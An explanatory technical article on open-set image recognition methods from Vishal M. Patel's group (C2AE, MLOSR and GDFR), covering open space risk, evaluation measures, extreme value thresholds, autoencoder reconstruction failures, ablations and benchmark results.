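# Vishal M. Patel's open-set recognition methods after C2AE

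## What is open-set recognition, and where did Patel's group start?

Open-set recognition is a computer vision task in which an image classifier must name the classes it was trained on (the known classes) and reject images of any other class (the unknown classes). For example, a digit reader trained only on 0 to 5 should read a 3 as a 3 and reject an 8. In 2019, Vishal M. Patel of Johns Hopkins University and his co-author Poojan Oza published C2AE, a method that rejects an image when a network cannot reconstruct it well. Within about a year, Patel's group released two more methods, a multi-task method known as MLOSR and a generative-discriminative method that surveys call GDFR. All three are meant to fix the same defect in ordinary image classifiers.

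### Why an ordinary classifier accepts everything

A typical classifier gives each known class a score for the image, called the class activation. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The probabilities of the known classes add up to 1, leaving no probability for "none of these". The classifier usually picks the class with the highest probability, so one that knows only dogs, frogs and birds will label a raccoon as one of those three.

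Softmax also discards the overall level of the activations. With three classes, activations of 1, 0 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.58, and so do activations of 11, 10 and 10. An image that matches no class can therefore get as high a top probability as one with strong activations.

The obvious fix is a threshold. In the common version, described by Neal, Olson and colleagues in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (2018), the classifier accepts the top class if its probability exceeds a fixed value and otherwise calls the image unknown. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016), objected that this rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) states the same objection as "uncertain is not unknown". Bendale and Boult added that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities for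 every known class. In one of their examples, a real photograph of a hammerhead shark got a softmax score of 0.57, while an artificial image built to fool the network got 0.98 for the same class. No threshold can accept the first and reject the second. Thresholding still helps somewhat. Fooling images are an extreme case, and an ordinary photograph from an unknown class, shown beside them, scored only 0.25.

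### The formal definition

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues first formally defined the task in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They started from support vector machines, an older type of classifier that separates two classes with a plane. Everything on one side of the plane gets the label "dog", even points very far from any dog in the training data. They call the region far from all known data "open space" because there is no basis for assigning a label there.

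Open space risk measures how much of this region a classifier claims. Take a recognition function *f* that equals 1 wherever the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. Let *O* be the open space that gets the label, and let *S* be a large ball that holds both *O* and the training examples of the class. Then

open space risk = (integral of *f* over *O*) / (integral of *f* over *S*).

Open space risk is the share of the labelled volume that lies far from the training examples. If a classifier labels ten units of volume "dog" and nine of them are far from any dog in the training set, the risk is 0.9.

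A classifier could bring this risk to zero by rejecting everything, so the definition has a second term. Open-set recognition means finding the function that minimises open space risk plus a constant times the empirical risk, which is the error on the training data. The constant balances the two. The definition doesn't specify how to measure "far", or in what space. Bendale and Boult proposed measuring distance among the activations near the end of the network instead of among pixels. Patel's group mostly used the quality of a rebuilt image instead to judge whether an input lies close to the known data.

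Open-set recognition resembles several other tasks. One-class novelty detection treats all the training data as a single "normal" class and determines only whether a new image belongs to it, without having to tell a dog from a frog. Classifiers with a reject option do tell classes apart. Mahdavi and Carvalho point out in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) that these classifiers reject inputs that fall ambiguously between two known classes, whereas open-set recognition rejects inputs that belong to none. Out-of-distribution detection is the most similar task, but its unknown images usually come from another dataset. For example, a network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, might have to detect pictures from the LSUN collection of scenes. Open-set tests more often split one dataset and hide some of its classes, so the unknown images share the camera, resolution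 and style of the known ones. The two tasks overlap, and researchers often run the same method on both.

### Measures and test splits

Researchers report four numbers, which measure different things. Closed-set accuracy is the share of known-class test images that the model labels correctly. It shows whether adding the ability to reject unknown images has made the model worse at ordinary classification.

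AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known image gets a more "known" score than a random unknown one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold, which makes methods easy to compare, but so a high AUROC does not guarantee that anyone can find a good threshold before seeing unknown images.

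The F-measure depends on the threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision (of the images given a label, the share for which it is correct) and recall (of the images that should get the label, the share that do). Precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.6 give an F-measure of 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72. Neal and colleagues reported AUROC and closed-set accuracy instead because, they argued, the F-measure mixes a model's quality with arbitrary calibration choices.

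Openness describes the test and not the method. Scheirer and colleagues defined it as

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)),

where the target classes are the ones the system should name. Suppose a test has 6 known and 4 unknown classes. The system trains on 6 classes, meets 10 in testing and should name 6, so openness is 1 − √(2 × 6 / (10 + 6)) = 1 − √0.75, or 13.4%. With no unknown classes it is zero. Neal and colleagues used a different formula, 1 − √(known classes / all test classes), which gives 22.5% for the same split, so two papers can report different openness for an identical test.

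Their paper also introduced the test splits that C2AE, MLOSR and many later methods use. SVHN contains house-number digits cropped from street photographs. TinyImageNet has 200 categories of shrunken photographs from ImageNet. In the two "CIFAR+" splits, the known classes are non-animal categories from CIFAR10, and the unknown classes are animal categories from CIFAR100, a sister dataset with more classes. Results are averages over five random choices of classes.

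| Split | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness, 2013 formula | Openness, 2018 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% | 72.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 68.4% |

A more open test can be easier. When Neal and colleagues ran the plain softmax threshold on these splits, it reached an AUROC of 0.677 on CIFAR10 and 0.816 on CIFAR+10, which is far more open. Presumably an animal is easier to tell from a truck than from another animal. The same baseline scored 0.886 on SVHN and only 0.577 on TinyImageNet, not much better than chance (0.5). A network can detect unknown images poorly even when it classifies known ones well. On CIFAR10, the network that scored 0.677 put about 80% of known images in the right class.

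### From sparse representation to C2AE

Patel's work on open-set recognition predates his deep-network methods. In *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition*, Zhang and Patel (2017), then both at Rutgers University, rebuilt a test image as a weighted sum of as few training images as possible. For each class, they then kept only the weights on that class's training images and measured how much of the test image was left unexplained. For an image from a known class, this error should be very small for one class and large for the others, whereas for an image from an unknown class, the weights spread thinly over many classes.

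This gave them two signals. For a known image, the error under the best class should be small, and the sum of the errors under all the other classes should be large. In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, where 0 to 5 were known and 6 to 9 were unknown, the second signal had clearly different distributions for the two groups. Two years later, C2AE used the same contrast between a matching class and a non-matching one, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

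That network is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. The reconstruction error here is the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the image and its rebuilt version. A network trained to rebuild only known classes should do worse on anything else, but this isn't guaranteed, since features learned from cats may also work well for rebuilding a dog. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the extra constraints in C2AE as a way to stop the autoencoder from reusing its learned features like this.

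In *C2AE*, Oza and Patel split training into two stages. They first train the encoder with a classifier, then freeze both so that the second stage cannot reduce closed-set accuracy. In the second stage, they train a decoder that receives the encoder's output and a class condition, a list with +1 for one class and −1 for all the others. Two small networks turn this list into multipliers and offsets, which rescale and shift the encoder's output before it reaches the decoder. When the condition matches the input's class, the decoder is trained to rebuild the input. When it doesn't match, the target is a training image from another class, so the decoder learns to rebuild the input badly. The total loss gives the matching case a weight of 0.9 and the non-matching case a weight of 0.1.

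The correct condition isn't known at test time, so the decoder reconstructs the image under every condition, one for each known class. With six known classes, it produces six reconstructions, and the system compares the smallest of the six errors with a threshold. If that error is below the threshold, the system treats the image as known and gives it the label the classifier chose; otherwise it treats the image as unknown. Because the label comes from the classifier, it could in principle differ from the class whose condition gave the smallest error. An unknown image should match none of the conditions and be reconstructed poorly under all of them. Testing takes longer with more known classes, since 20 classes require 20 passes through the decoder for each image.

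Training with the wrong conditions also indicates what the errors on unknown images might look like, without using any unknown images. On SVHN, Oza and Patel found that the training errors under right and wrong conditions had similar distributions to the test errors on known and unknown images, respectively. They could therefore set the threshold from training data alone, by modelling the extreme values where the two training distributions overlap. The calculation also needs a guess at how common unknown images will be. In their test on face photographs, they derived this guess from the openness of the test, which the operator of a real system wouldn't know, but a fixed guess of one half did nearly as well.

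The face test, with 12 known people and between 18 and 5,705 unknown ones, also compared what each part of the method contributes. A softmax threshold gave the lowest F-measure. A decoder trained without wrong conditions did better, but its F-measure fell quickly as the number of unknown people grew, while the version trained with them stayed fairly steady. The two versions also set their thresholds differently, and the one without wrong conditions used a rule of thumb based on the largest training error. Some of the gain may therefore come from the better threshold rather than a better decoder.

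### The order of the papers

MLOSR is better described as a simpler companion to C2AE than as its successor. Oza and Patel wrote both papers within months of each other. MLOSR keeps the classifier and the decoder but drops the class conditions, so it rebuilds each image only once. The MLOSR preprint is dated 7 March 2019 and the *C2AE* preprint 2 April 2019, but C2AE was submitted first. It appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, whose submission deadline for that year was 16 November 2018 according to IEEE Computer Society's *The 30th IEEE/CVF Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition* (2018).

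*Generative-Discriminative Feature Representations for Open-Set Recognition* (GDFR) came later, at CVPR in June 2020, and from a larger team. Perera, Morariu and colleagues (2020) shifted the focus from reconstruction error back to class activations, which they tried to lower for unknown images. Pramuditha Perera was at Johns Hopkins with Patel and did the work as an intern at Adobe Research. Vlad Morariu, Rajiv Jain, Varun Manjunatha and Curtis Wigington were at Adobe Research, and Vicente Ordonez was at the University of Virginia. In September, Perera and Patel followed with *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (2020), written with Rui Shao and Pong Yuen. Oza and Patel link out-of-distribution inputs to concerns about AI safety in the MLOSR paper, but all of these are technical papers, not policy statements.

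## How does the multi-task method decide that an image belongs to no known class?

MLOSR, short for "multi-task learning based open-set recognition", labels an image as unknown when its reconstruction error reaches a cut-off. A decoder reconstructs the image, and a classifier picks the most likely known class, which becomes the image's label if the error is below the cut-off. The classifier's confidence doesn't affect this decision, so MLOSR can reject an image that the classifier labels with high confidence or accept one it finds ambiguous.

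### Training one encoder for two tasks

*Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Oza and Patel, 2019) describes MLOSR, in which an encoder passes its output to both a classifier and a decoder. In an experiment with 64 × 64 greyscale photographs, the encoder reduced each image's 4,096 pixel values to 512 numbers. From those numbers, the classifier computed a probability for each known class and the decoder rebuilt the image.

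The three networks train together on a single loss:

total loss = 0.5 × cross-entropy + 0.5 × reconstruction error.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to an image's correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The reconstruction error is the L1 distance, the sum of absolute pixel differences, as in C2AE. Training averages both terms over batches of 64 images and adjusts the classifier to lower the cross-entropy, the decoder to lower the reconstruction error, and the encoder to lower both.

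C2AE freezes its encoder before training the decoder, which protects closed-set accuracy. MLOSR lacks this protection, so better reconstruction could make its classification worse. Oza and Patel don't report MLOSR's closed-set accuracy on the standard splits, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

The equal weights also don't guarantee that the classification and reconstruction losses have equal influence. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, which Oza and Patel scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the decoder misses each value by 0.05 on average, the L1 distance is about 154. A classifier that guesses at random among six classes has a cross-entropy of only 1.79. Reconstruction therefore makes up nearly all of the total loss, unless the code divides the reconstruction error by the number of pixels, which the published formula doesn't do.

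At test time, MLOSR passes the image through each network once, however many known classes there are, so it needs much less computation than C2AE when there are many classes.

### Setting the cut-off with extreme value theory

No unknown images are available during training, so the cut-off has to come from the errors on known images. Oza and Patel reason that the best cut-off must lie among the largest of these errors, where the error distributions of known and unknown images overlap. To model this region, they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the 20 largest training errors.

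Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, give the standard form of this distribution. Take only the values above a high starting point, and let *y* be the amount by which a value exceeds it. For many kinds of data, the probability that the excess is at most *y* is then approximately

*H*(*y*) = 1 − (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*),

where the scale *σ* sets how spread out the excesses are and the shape *ξ* sets how quickly very large values become rare. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes 1 − *e*^(−*y*/*σ*). MLOSR rejects an image when *H* reaches 0.5.

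Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tail starts at an error of 0.20, the scale is 0.02 and the shape is 0. An image with an error of 0.21 exceeds the start by 0.01, so *H* is 1 − *e*^(−0.5), or 0.39, and MLOSR accepts it. An error of 0.23 gives 1 − *e*^(−1.5), or 0.78, and MLOSR rejects the image. The cut-off is an error of about 0.214. An image with an error below 0.20 isn't in the tail, so MLOSR gives it a label.

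The exponents in the MLOSR preprint's formula, 1/*ξ* and *y*/*σ*, both appear to lack a minus sign. As written, the formula would give the error of 0.21 a probability of 1 − *e*^(0.5), or −0.65, which is impossible. This is probably a typing error, since Zhang and Patel had fitted the same distribution to reconstruction errors two years earlier with the minus sign.

The preprint also contains two opposite versions of the threshold rule. In the pseudocode for testing, an image is known if its fitted probability is below the threshold. In the experiments section, Oza and Patel write that an image with a probability below 0.5 is unknown. Only the pseudocode makes sense, because *H* rises with the error. Under the other rule, MLOSR would accept only the images it rebuilds worst. Zhang and Patel likewise rejected an image when the fitted probability was above their threshold. The slip may have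 occurred because elsewhere Oza and Patel describe the score as the probability that an error comes from a known class. That would be 1 − *H*, which is low for unknown images.

The generalized Pareto distribution is a sound choice because it is suited to modelling a set of the largest values. The related generalized extreme value distribution describes only the maximum of a large batch of values. Vignotto and Engelke criticise an earlier open-set method, the extreme value machine, for fitting the generalized extreme value distribution to a set of the largest values.

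It is less clear how much the fitting adds. The tail holds the 20 largest training errors, and a fitted probability of 0.5 marks its middle, so the cut-off should fall near the tenth-largest error. Using that error as the cut-off would probably give a similar result. The rule is also very lenient. The TinyImageNet split has 20 known classes with 500 training images each, so only about ten of the 10,000 training images, or 0.1%, lie beyond the cut-off. MLOSR will reject a larger share of new images from known classes, because networks usually reconstruct their training images better than new ones. Oza and Patel kept the tail at 20 errors in every experiment, so the share of training images beyond the cut-off shrinks as the training set grows.

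### What each part contributes

Oza and Patel tested the parts of MLOSR on COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects in varying poses. They picked 15 objects at random as known classes and raised the number of unknown classes from 15 to 85, which took openness from 18% to 49%. They averaged the F-measure over five random trials and compared four variants, listed here from worst to best:

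1. An ordinary classifier that rejects an image when its top softmax probability is below 0.5.
2. A classifier and a separately trained autoencoder, with no shared encoder. This variant rejects an image when its reconstruction error is more than half the largest error seen in training.
3. MLOSR's shared encoder, with the same "half the largest error" rule.
4. The full MLOSR, with the cut-off from extreme value theory.

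The gain from sharing the encoder is the most informative result, because the versions with and without a shared encoder use the same rejection rule and network designs. One plausible explanation is that an encoder that also has to separate the known classes keeps less of the generic detail that would help rebuild an unfamiliar object. Oza and Patel didn't test this.

The last step is harder to interpret because the rule that the full method beat, "half the largest error", is crude. A single badly rebuilt training image can move that cut-off a long way. The result doesn't show that the fitted distribution would beat other sensible choices, such as the error that 95% of held-out known images stay below.

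### Results on the standard splits

For the main comparison, Oza and Patel used the splits and network designs of Neal and colleagues, along with MNIST, handwritten digits split into six known and four unknown classes. The table gives AUROC averaged over five random choices of classes. OpenMax is Bendale and Boult's method, OSRCI is Neal and colleagues' counterfactual-image method, and CROSR is another reconstruction-based method from 2019. Oza and Patel took all the competing methods' scores from earlier papers.

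| Split | Softmax threshold | OpenMax | OSRCI | CROSR | MLOSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.699 | – | 0.845 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.838 | – | 0.895 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.827 | – | 0.877 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.586 | 0.670 | 0.718 |

On the two datasets of digits, CROSR is ahead of MLOSR, which barely improves on OSRCI. MLOSR does better on photographs of objects, beating OSRCI by 0.146 on CIFAR10 and by 0.132 on TinyImageNet, where it also beats CROSR by 0.048. Even so, its TinyImageNet score of 0.718 means that in about 28% of random pairs of a known and an unknown image, MLOSR rebuilds the unknown one better.

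These gains in AUROC must come from the networks and their training, not from extreme value theory. AUROC depends only on how the images rank, and *H* rises with the error, so converting errors to probabilities never reverses the order of two images. In the example above, errors of 0.21 and 0.23 become 0.39 and 0.78, and the second image still ranks as more unusual. The conversion could even lower AUROC slightly, because every error below the start of the tail becomes zero and those images tie. The extreme value step only sets the threshold, so it can help only with measures that depend on one, such as the F-measure.

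The second set of experiments did use the F-measure. Oza and Patel trained on all ten CIFAR10 classes and took the unknown images from ImageNet and LSUN, either cropped or shrunk to CIFAR10's size. They used two encoders, a 13-layer VGGNet and a 92-layer DenseNet.

| Encoder and method | ImageNet, cropped | ImageNet, resized | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, softmax threshold | 0.639 | 0.653 | 0.642 | 0.647 |
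| VGGNet, CROSR | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| VGGNet, MLOSR | 0.837 | 0.826 | 0.783 | 0.801 |
| DenseNet, softmax threshold | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.697 | 0.722 |
| DenseNet, CROSR | 0.733 | 0.763 | 0.714 | 0.731 |
| DenseNet, MLOSR | 0.903 | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.929 |

On average, MLOSR's F-measure is 0.08 higher than CROSR's with VGGNet and 0.16 higher with DenseNet. If half the test images are unknown, a system that labels every CIFAR10 image correctly but never rejects anything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F-measure is then 0.67, though the exact figure depends on how the score is averaged over classes. The softmax threshold therefore does little better than accepting everything, while MLOSR rejects many unknown images.

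The F-measure doesn't show why MLOSR scores higher, though, because a better classifier, a better ranking of errors and a better cut-off can all raise it. The larger encoder raised MLOSR's average from 0.81 to 0.90 but left CROSR's almost unchanged, and any of the three could be responsible.

### When the decoder rebuilds unknown images well

MLOSR, like C2AE, relies on unknown images being harder to rebuild than known ones, but other researchers have found many exceptions. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) noted in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* that an autoencoder sometimes generalises so well that it also rebuilds anomalies, which then go undetected.

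One clear example comes from Pramuditha Perera, who later worked on GDFR with Patel. In *OCGAN*, Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019) trained an autoencoder only on images of the digit 8, and it also rebuilt 1, 5, 6 and 9 well. To find out why, they decoded points along a path between the encodings of two different 8s, and some of the resulting images looked like a 1. The autoencoder had only learned to place 8s in certain spots, and nothing in its training controlled what lay between them, so the encoder could place a real 1 in one of these gaps and the decoder could rebuild it.

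The effect can be strong enough that unfamiliar images get lower errors than familiar ones. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained autoencoders on nine of the ten MNIST digits and tested whether reconstruction error could identify the missing digit. The AUROC was 0.843 when the missing digit was 2, but only 0.131 when it was 1, because the autoencoder usually reconstructed the unfamiliar 1s better than the digits it had trained on. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR10 photographs scored 0.175 against SVHN house numbers and 0.006 against plain grey images, yet it detected random noise perfectly. Plain images have little detail to get wrong, so a low error may only mean that the image is simple.

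Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that the problem is unavoidable for the simplest autoencoders, which are linear. A linear autoencoder has no nonlinear steps. It projects its input onto a flat surface, such as a plane, and perfectly rebuilds every point on that surface, including points arbitrarily far from all the training data. To look for similar failures in a nonlinear network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they decoded points across its two-dimensional encoding space. They found an artificial image that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the smallest error on any training image was 8.47.

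These failures appeared only in some runs, depending on the chosen digits and the random starting weights. Some vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Someone with no unknown images to test on can't easily tell a good run from a bad one, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for images that a trained autoencoder rebuilds when it shouldn't.

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) give a geometric explanation for why an image from an unknown class can have a small reconstruction error. If two known classes are two lines through the origin, a linear network that reconstructs both lines must also reconstruct any sum of a point on one and a point on the other, and these sums fill the plane. Nonlinear networks can in principle reconstruct only the lines, but training on reconstruction alone does not penalize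 them for reconstructing the rest of the plane too. In an experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as the known digits, a 1 had a small error because it lay close to the space spanned by the known digits.

None of these researchers tested MLOSR, and their results don't apply to it directly because its encoder must also produce features for a classifier. MLOSR's AUROC of 0.989 on MNIST is far above the average of 0.677 that Yoon and colleagues found for plain autoencoders on the same dataset. The splits differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that MLOSR avoids the worst of the problem on digits.

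However, nothing in MLOSR's loss discourages the decoder from reconstructing unknown images well. The loss only rewards good reconstructions, while C2AE also trains its decoder to produce bad ones under the wrong class condition. The extreme value step can't compensate, because an unknown image with a small error falls below the start of the tail. MLOSR then accepts the image and gives it the label the classifier scores highest. Lowering the cut-off far enough to catch it would also reject many known images. Oza and Patel's tests may understate the problem, since their unknown images for the CIFAR10 model were mostly detailed photographs. They didn't test that model on SVHN or plain images, on which ordinary autoencoders do worst.

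Later work addresses the problem during training. Yoon and colleagues repeatedly generate images that the autoencoder rebuilds well and then train it to rebuild them worse. This raised the AUROC for a held-out digit 1 from 0.131 to 0.919, and for SVHN against CIFAR10 from 0.175 to 0.920, but it adds a slow sampling procedure to the training loop. Yamaç and colleagues distort known images and train the network to restore the clean version while keeping its output away from the distorted one. They also train a second autoencoder on the encodings of the first. Together with masking and a sparsity penalty, these changes raised the AUROC on their digit test from 0.893 to 0.929, and the network began to turn 1s into 7s. On CIFAR10, with one class known at a time, their best average was only 0.717.

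Another option is to stop reconstructing pixels. In *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou (2022) argues that reconstruction error is a valid measure of novelty only under two conditions. The image's encoding must fall in the region that encodings of known images occupy, and the decoder must turn every point in that region into a known image. When both conditions hold, an unknown image is reconstructed as something that looks like a known one, so the error is large. MLOSR does not check whether an image's encoding falls in that region.

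Zhou's remedy is to compress the encoding space tightly, check whether each input falls inside it, and rebuild the classifier's internal features instead of the image. These features leave out most detail that doesn't help tell classes apart, so the decoder has less to recover from a small space. When set to accept 95% of images from CIFAR100 (the known data), the method wrongly accepted only 0.2% of cropped images from TinyImageNet (the unknown data). The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) likewise describes feature reconstruction as a promising alternative to pixel comparison, which it considers unpopular because of the computation needed for training.

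## How does the generative-discriminative method make unknown images score low, and what was built on it?

Like MLOSR, GDFR reconstructs every image, but it gives a classifier both the image and its reconstruction instead of comparing the reconstruction error with a cut-off. It rejects the image if the highest class activation is too low. This could make GDFR rely less on unknown images being reconstructed poorly, because the classifier can also use the original image.

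### The unknown images that score high

Perera and colleagues wanted to lower the class activations of unknown images that an ordinary classifier scores highly. Perera's dissertation, *Deep Learning Based Novelty Detection* (2020), has a chapter on the method and explains why some unknown images score highly. For each class, the last layer of a classifier divides the feature space in two, and the activation grows with an image's depth on the class's side. An unknown image that has nothing in common with any known class should land near all the boundaries, where its activations are low enough for a threshold to reject it. But an unknown image with a part that resembles a known class can land deep on that class's side and score as high as a real member of the class.

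Perera attributes the high scores of unknown images to the features a classifier learns, which separate the known classes but can leave out everything else. If colour were enough to tell frogs from the other known animals, for instance, a green truck might get a high score for "frog". GDFR is therefore designed to make the network learn more about each image than classification requires, using a generative model and self-supervision (training on labels made from the data itself).

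### How GDFR trains and tests

The generative model in the basic version is an autoencoder. Training has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on images of the known classes.
2. Reconstruct each training image and stack the reconstruction on the original. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), so the stack has six.
3. Train a classifier to predict the class from the stack.
4. Flip or rotate the image at random, stack the result with its own reconstruction, and train a second output branch of the same classifier to predict which transformation it was.

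The last two steps share one loss:

total loss = 0.8 × classification loss + 0.2 × transformation loss,

where both terms are cross-entropies. To tell an upright horse from an upside-down one, the network has to learn something about the shape of a horse, even if colour alone would separate horses from the other classes.

Perera used 14 transformations, combining horizontal and vertical flips with rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. These can produce only eight different results for a square image. For example, flipping it both ways is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Unless Perera also used other transformations, some of the 14 labels describe identical images, and even a perfect network could predict the correct label at most 57% of the time (8/14). The network can still learn to distinguish the eight results.

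The dissertation is also unclear about whether the autoencoder stays fixed in the later steps. The text describes training the autoencoder first and the classifier second, but the pseudocode updates both networks with the shared loss. That loss has no reconstruction term, so following the pseudocode could make the reconstructions less faithful as training continues.

At test time, GDFR does not use the transformation branch. It reconstructs the image once, passes the six channels through the classifier and compares the highest activation with a threshold. Perera set the threshold so that at least 90% of known validation images pass, which is much stricter than MLOSR's cut-off.

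### Why would a mismatched pair score low?

Perera explains the method by treating the mismatch between an image and its reconstruction as an extra axis in the feature space. The mismatch is small for known images and large for unknown ones, so the classifier can tilt its class boundaries until a large mismatch puts an image outside every class.

However, nothing in training forces the classifier to use the mismatch between an image and its reconstruction. The classifier sees only known images, whose reconstructions are mostly faithful, so a boundary that ignores the mismatch fits the training data about as well as one that uses it. When a known image does have a poor reconstruction, the loss still rewards a high score for its class, which discourages the classifier from lowering scores when there is a mismatch. GDFR has no counterpart to C2AE's training with wrong class conditions. One such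 counterpart would be to train on an image paired with the reconstruction of a different image.

The loss doesn't control the overall level of the activations either, because cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities, which don't depend on that level. Yet GDFR rejects images whose highest activation is low.

Low scores for unknown images must therefore come from how the network generalises. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) describes Dhamija and colleagues' finding that unknown images usually produce features of smaller magnitude than known ones. Smaller features tend to give smaller activations. A mismatch between an image and its reconstruction may weaken the features further, because the classifier has never trained on mismatched pairs. Perera could have tested this by swapping the reconstructions of known images and measuring whether the activations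 fall, but the dissertation reports no such test.

### What each part contributes

The dissertation includes an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to measure their contribution. In it, the six animal classes of CIFAR10 were known and the four vehicle classes were unknown.

| Version | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 89.7% | 0.844 |
| Reconstruction added to the input | 91.5% | 0.884 |
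| Self-supervision added | 92.4% | 0.888 |
| Both added (GDFR) | 92.6% | 0.912 |

Each part alone raises AUROC by about 0.04, and the two together raise it by 0.068. Perera also tried detecting unknown images from the reconstructions alone, which gave an AUROC of only 0.667. The autoencoder blurred every image, and it lost more detail on the vehicles than on the animals, but not enough to separate them reliably. Adding the same reconstructions to a classifier's input still helped, which is the best argument for using GDFR instead of a threshold on pixel error.

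It's less clear that the mismatch explains the gain. Adding the reconstruction also raised closed-set accuracy, the accuracy on known images, by 1.8 points, and it isn't obvious why detecting mismatches would do that. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that a classifier's closed-set and open-set performance are highly correlated, and that improving the first also improves the second. The blurred copy may instead have made the network a better classifier, perhaps by emphasizing overall shape.

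The last row of the table is stronger evidence for Perera's explanation. When self-supervision is already used, adding the reconstruction raises accuracy by only 0.2 points but AUROC by 0.024. Better classification probably can't explain all of the AUROC gain. Chance might explain some of it, because GDFR scored about 0.014 lower than in the ablation when Perera and colleagues ran it on the same split with the same loss weights (0.8 and 0.2) in a separate study of those weights.

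| Classification weight | Self-supervision weight | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 90.77% | 0.8876 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 91.90% | 0.8844 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 91.75% | 0.8735 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 92.53% | 0.8909 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 92.72% | 0.8985 |

Perera and colleagues conclude that the weights matter little but that a low weight on self-supervision works best. Equal weights did worst, so the scores don't change smoothly with the weighting. Two of the five settings did no better than the ablation's version without self-supervision, which scored 0.884. With one run per setting, it's hard to tell a real effect of the weights from noise.

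They chose the weights by measuring performance on unknown classes, which someone building a real system couldn't do. The split used for this differs from the five in the main CIFAR10 test, but all of them draw on the same ten classes. The resulting bias is probably small, because the best and worst settings differ by only 0.025.

Perera also examined the eight vehicle images with the highest activations in the ordinary classifier. None closely resembled an animal. After adjusting for the different ranges of the two networks' scores, GDFR cut the activations of six of the eight by at least half. This is weak evidence because the images were picked for their extreme scores in one network. A second ordinary classifier, trained from different random weights, would probably score many of them lower too.

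### Results on the standard splits

Perera ran the main test with the splits and basic network designs of Neal and colleagues, then repeated it with WideResNet, a larger classifier. The softmax figures are those Neal and colleagues reported.

| Split | AUROC, softmax threshold | AUROC, GDFR | AUROC, GDFR with WideResNet | Accuracy, GDFR | Accuracy, GDFR with WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
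| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.677 | 0.807 | 0.831 | 92.8% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.928 | 0.915 | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.913 | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.608 | 0.647 | 49.2% | 55.9% |

GDFR beats the softmax threshold on every split, but some of the gain may not come from its two new parts. On CIFAR10, the network used for the softmax result classified about 80% of known images correctly, while GDFR's classifier, which has nearly the same design, reached 92.8%. Better training of an ordinary classifier might therefore have closed part of the 0.13 gap. The ablation can't be used to check this because it covers a different and probably easier split, on which the ordinary classifier already scored 0.844.

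On TinyImageNet, GDFR with the basic network improves AUROC by only 0.031 over softmax thresholding and mislabels half of the known images. Using WideResNet helps on TinyImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR10. On the two CIFAR+ splits, it raises accuracy by three points but lowers AUROC by 0.013, so a more accurate classifier isn't always better at rejecting unknown images.

Perera also varied the generative model on CIFAR10. An autoencoder with a classifier attached to its encoding raised the average AUROC from 0.808 to 0.820, and switching to WideResNet raised it to 0.831. Replacing the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, raised it to 0.836. Some changes lowered AUROC on individual splits. For example, the last change lowered it from 0.817 to 0.792 on one of the five splits.

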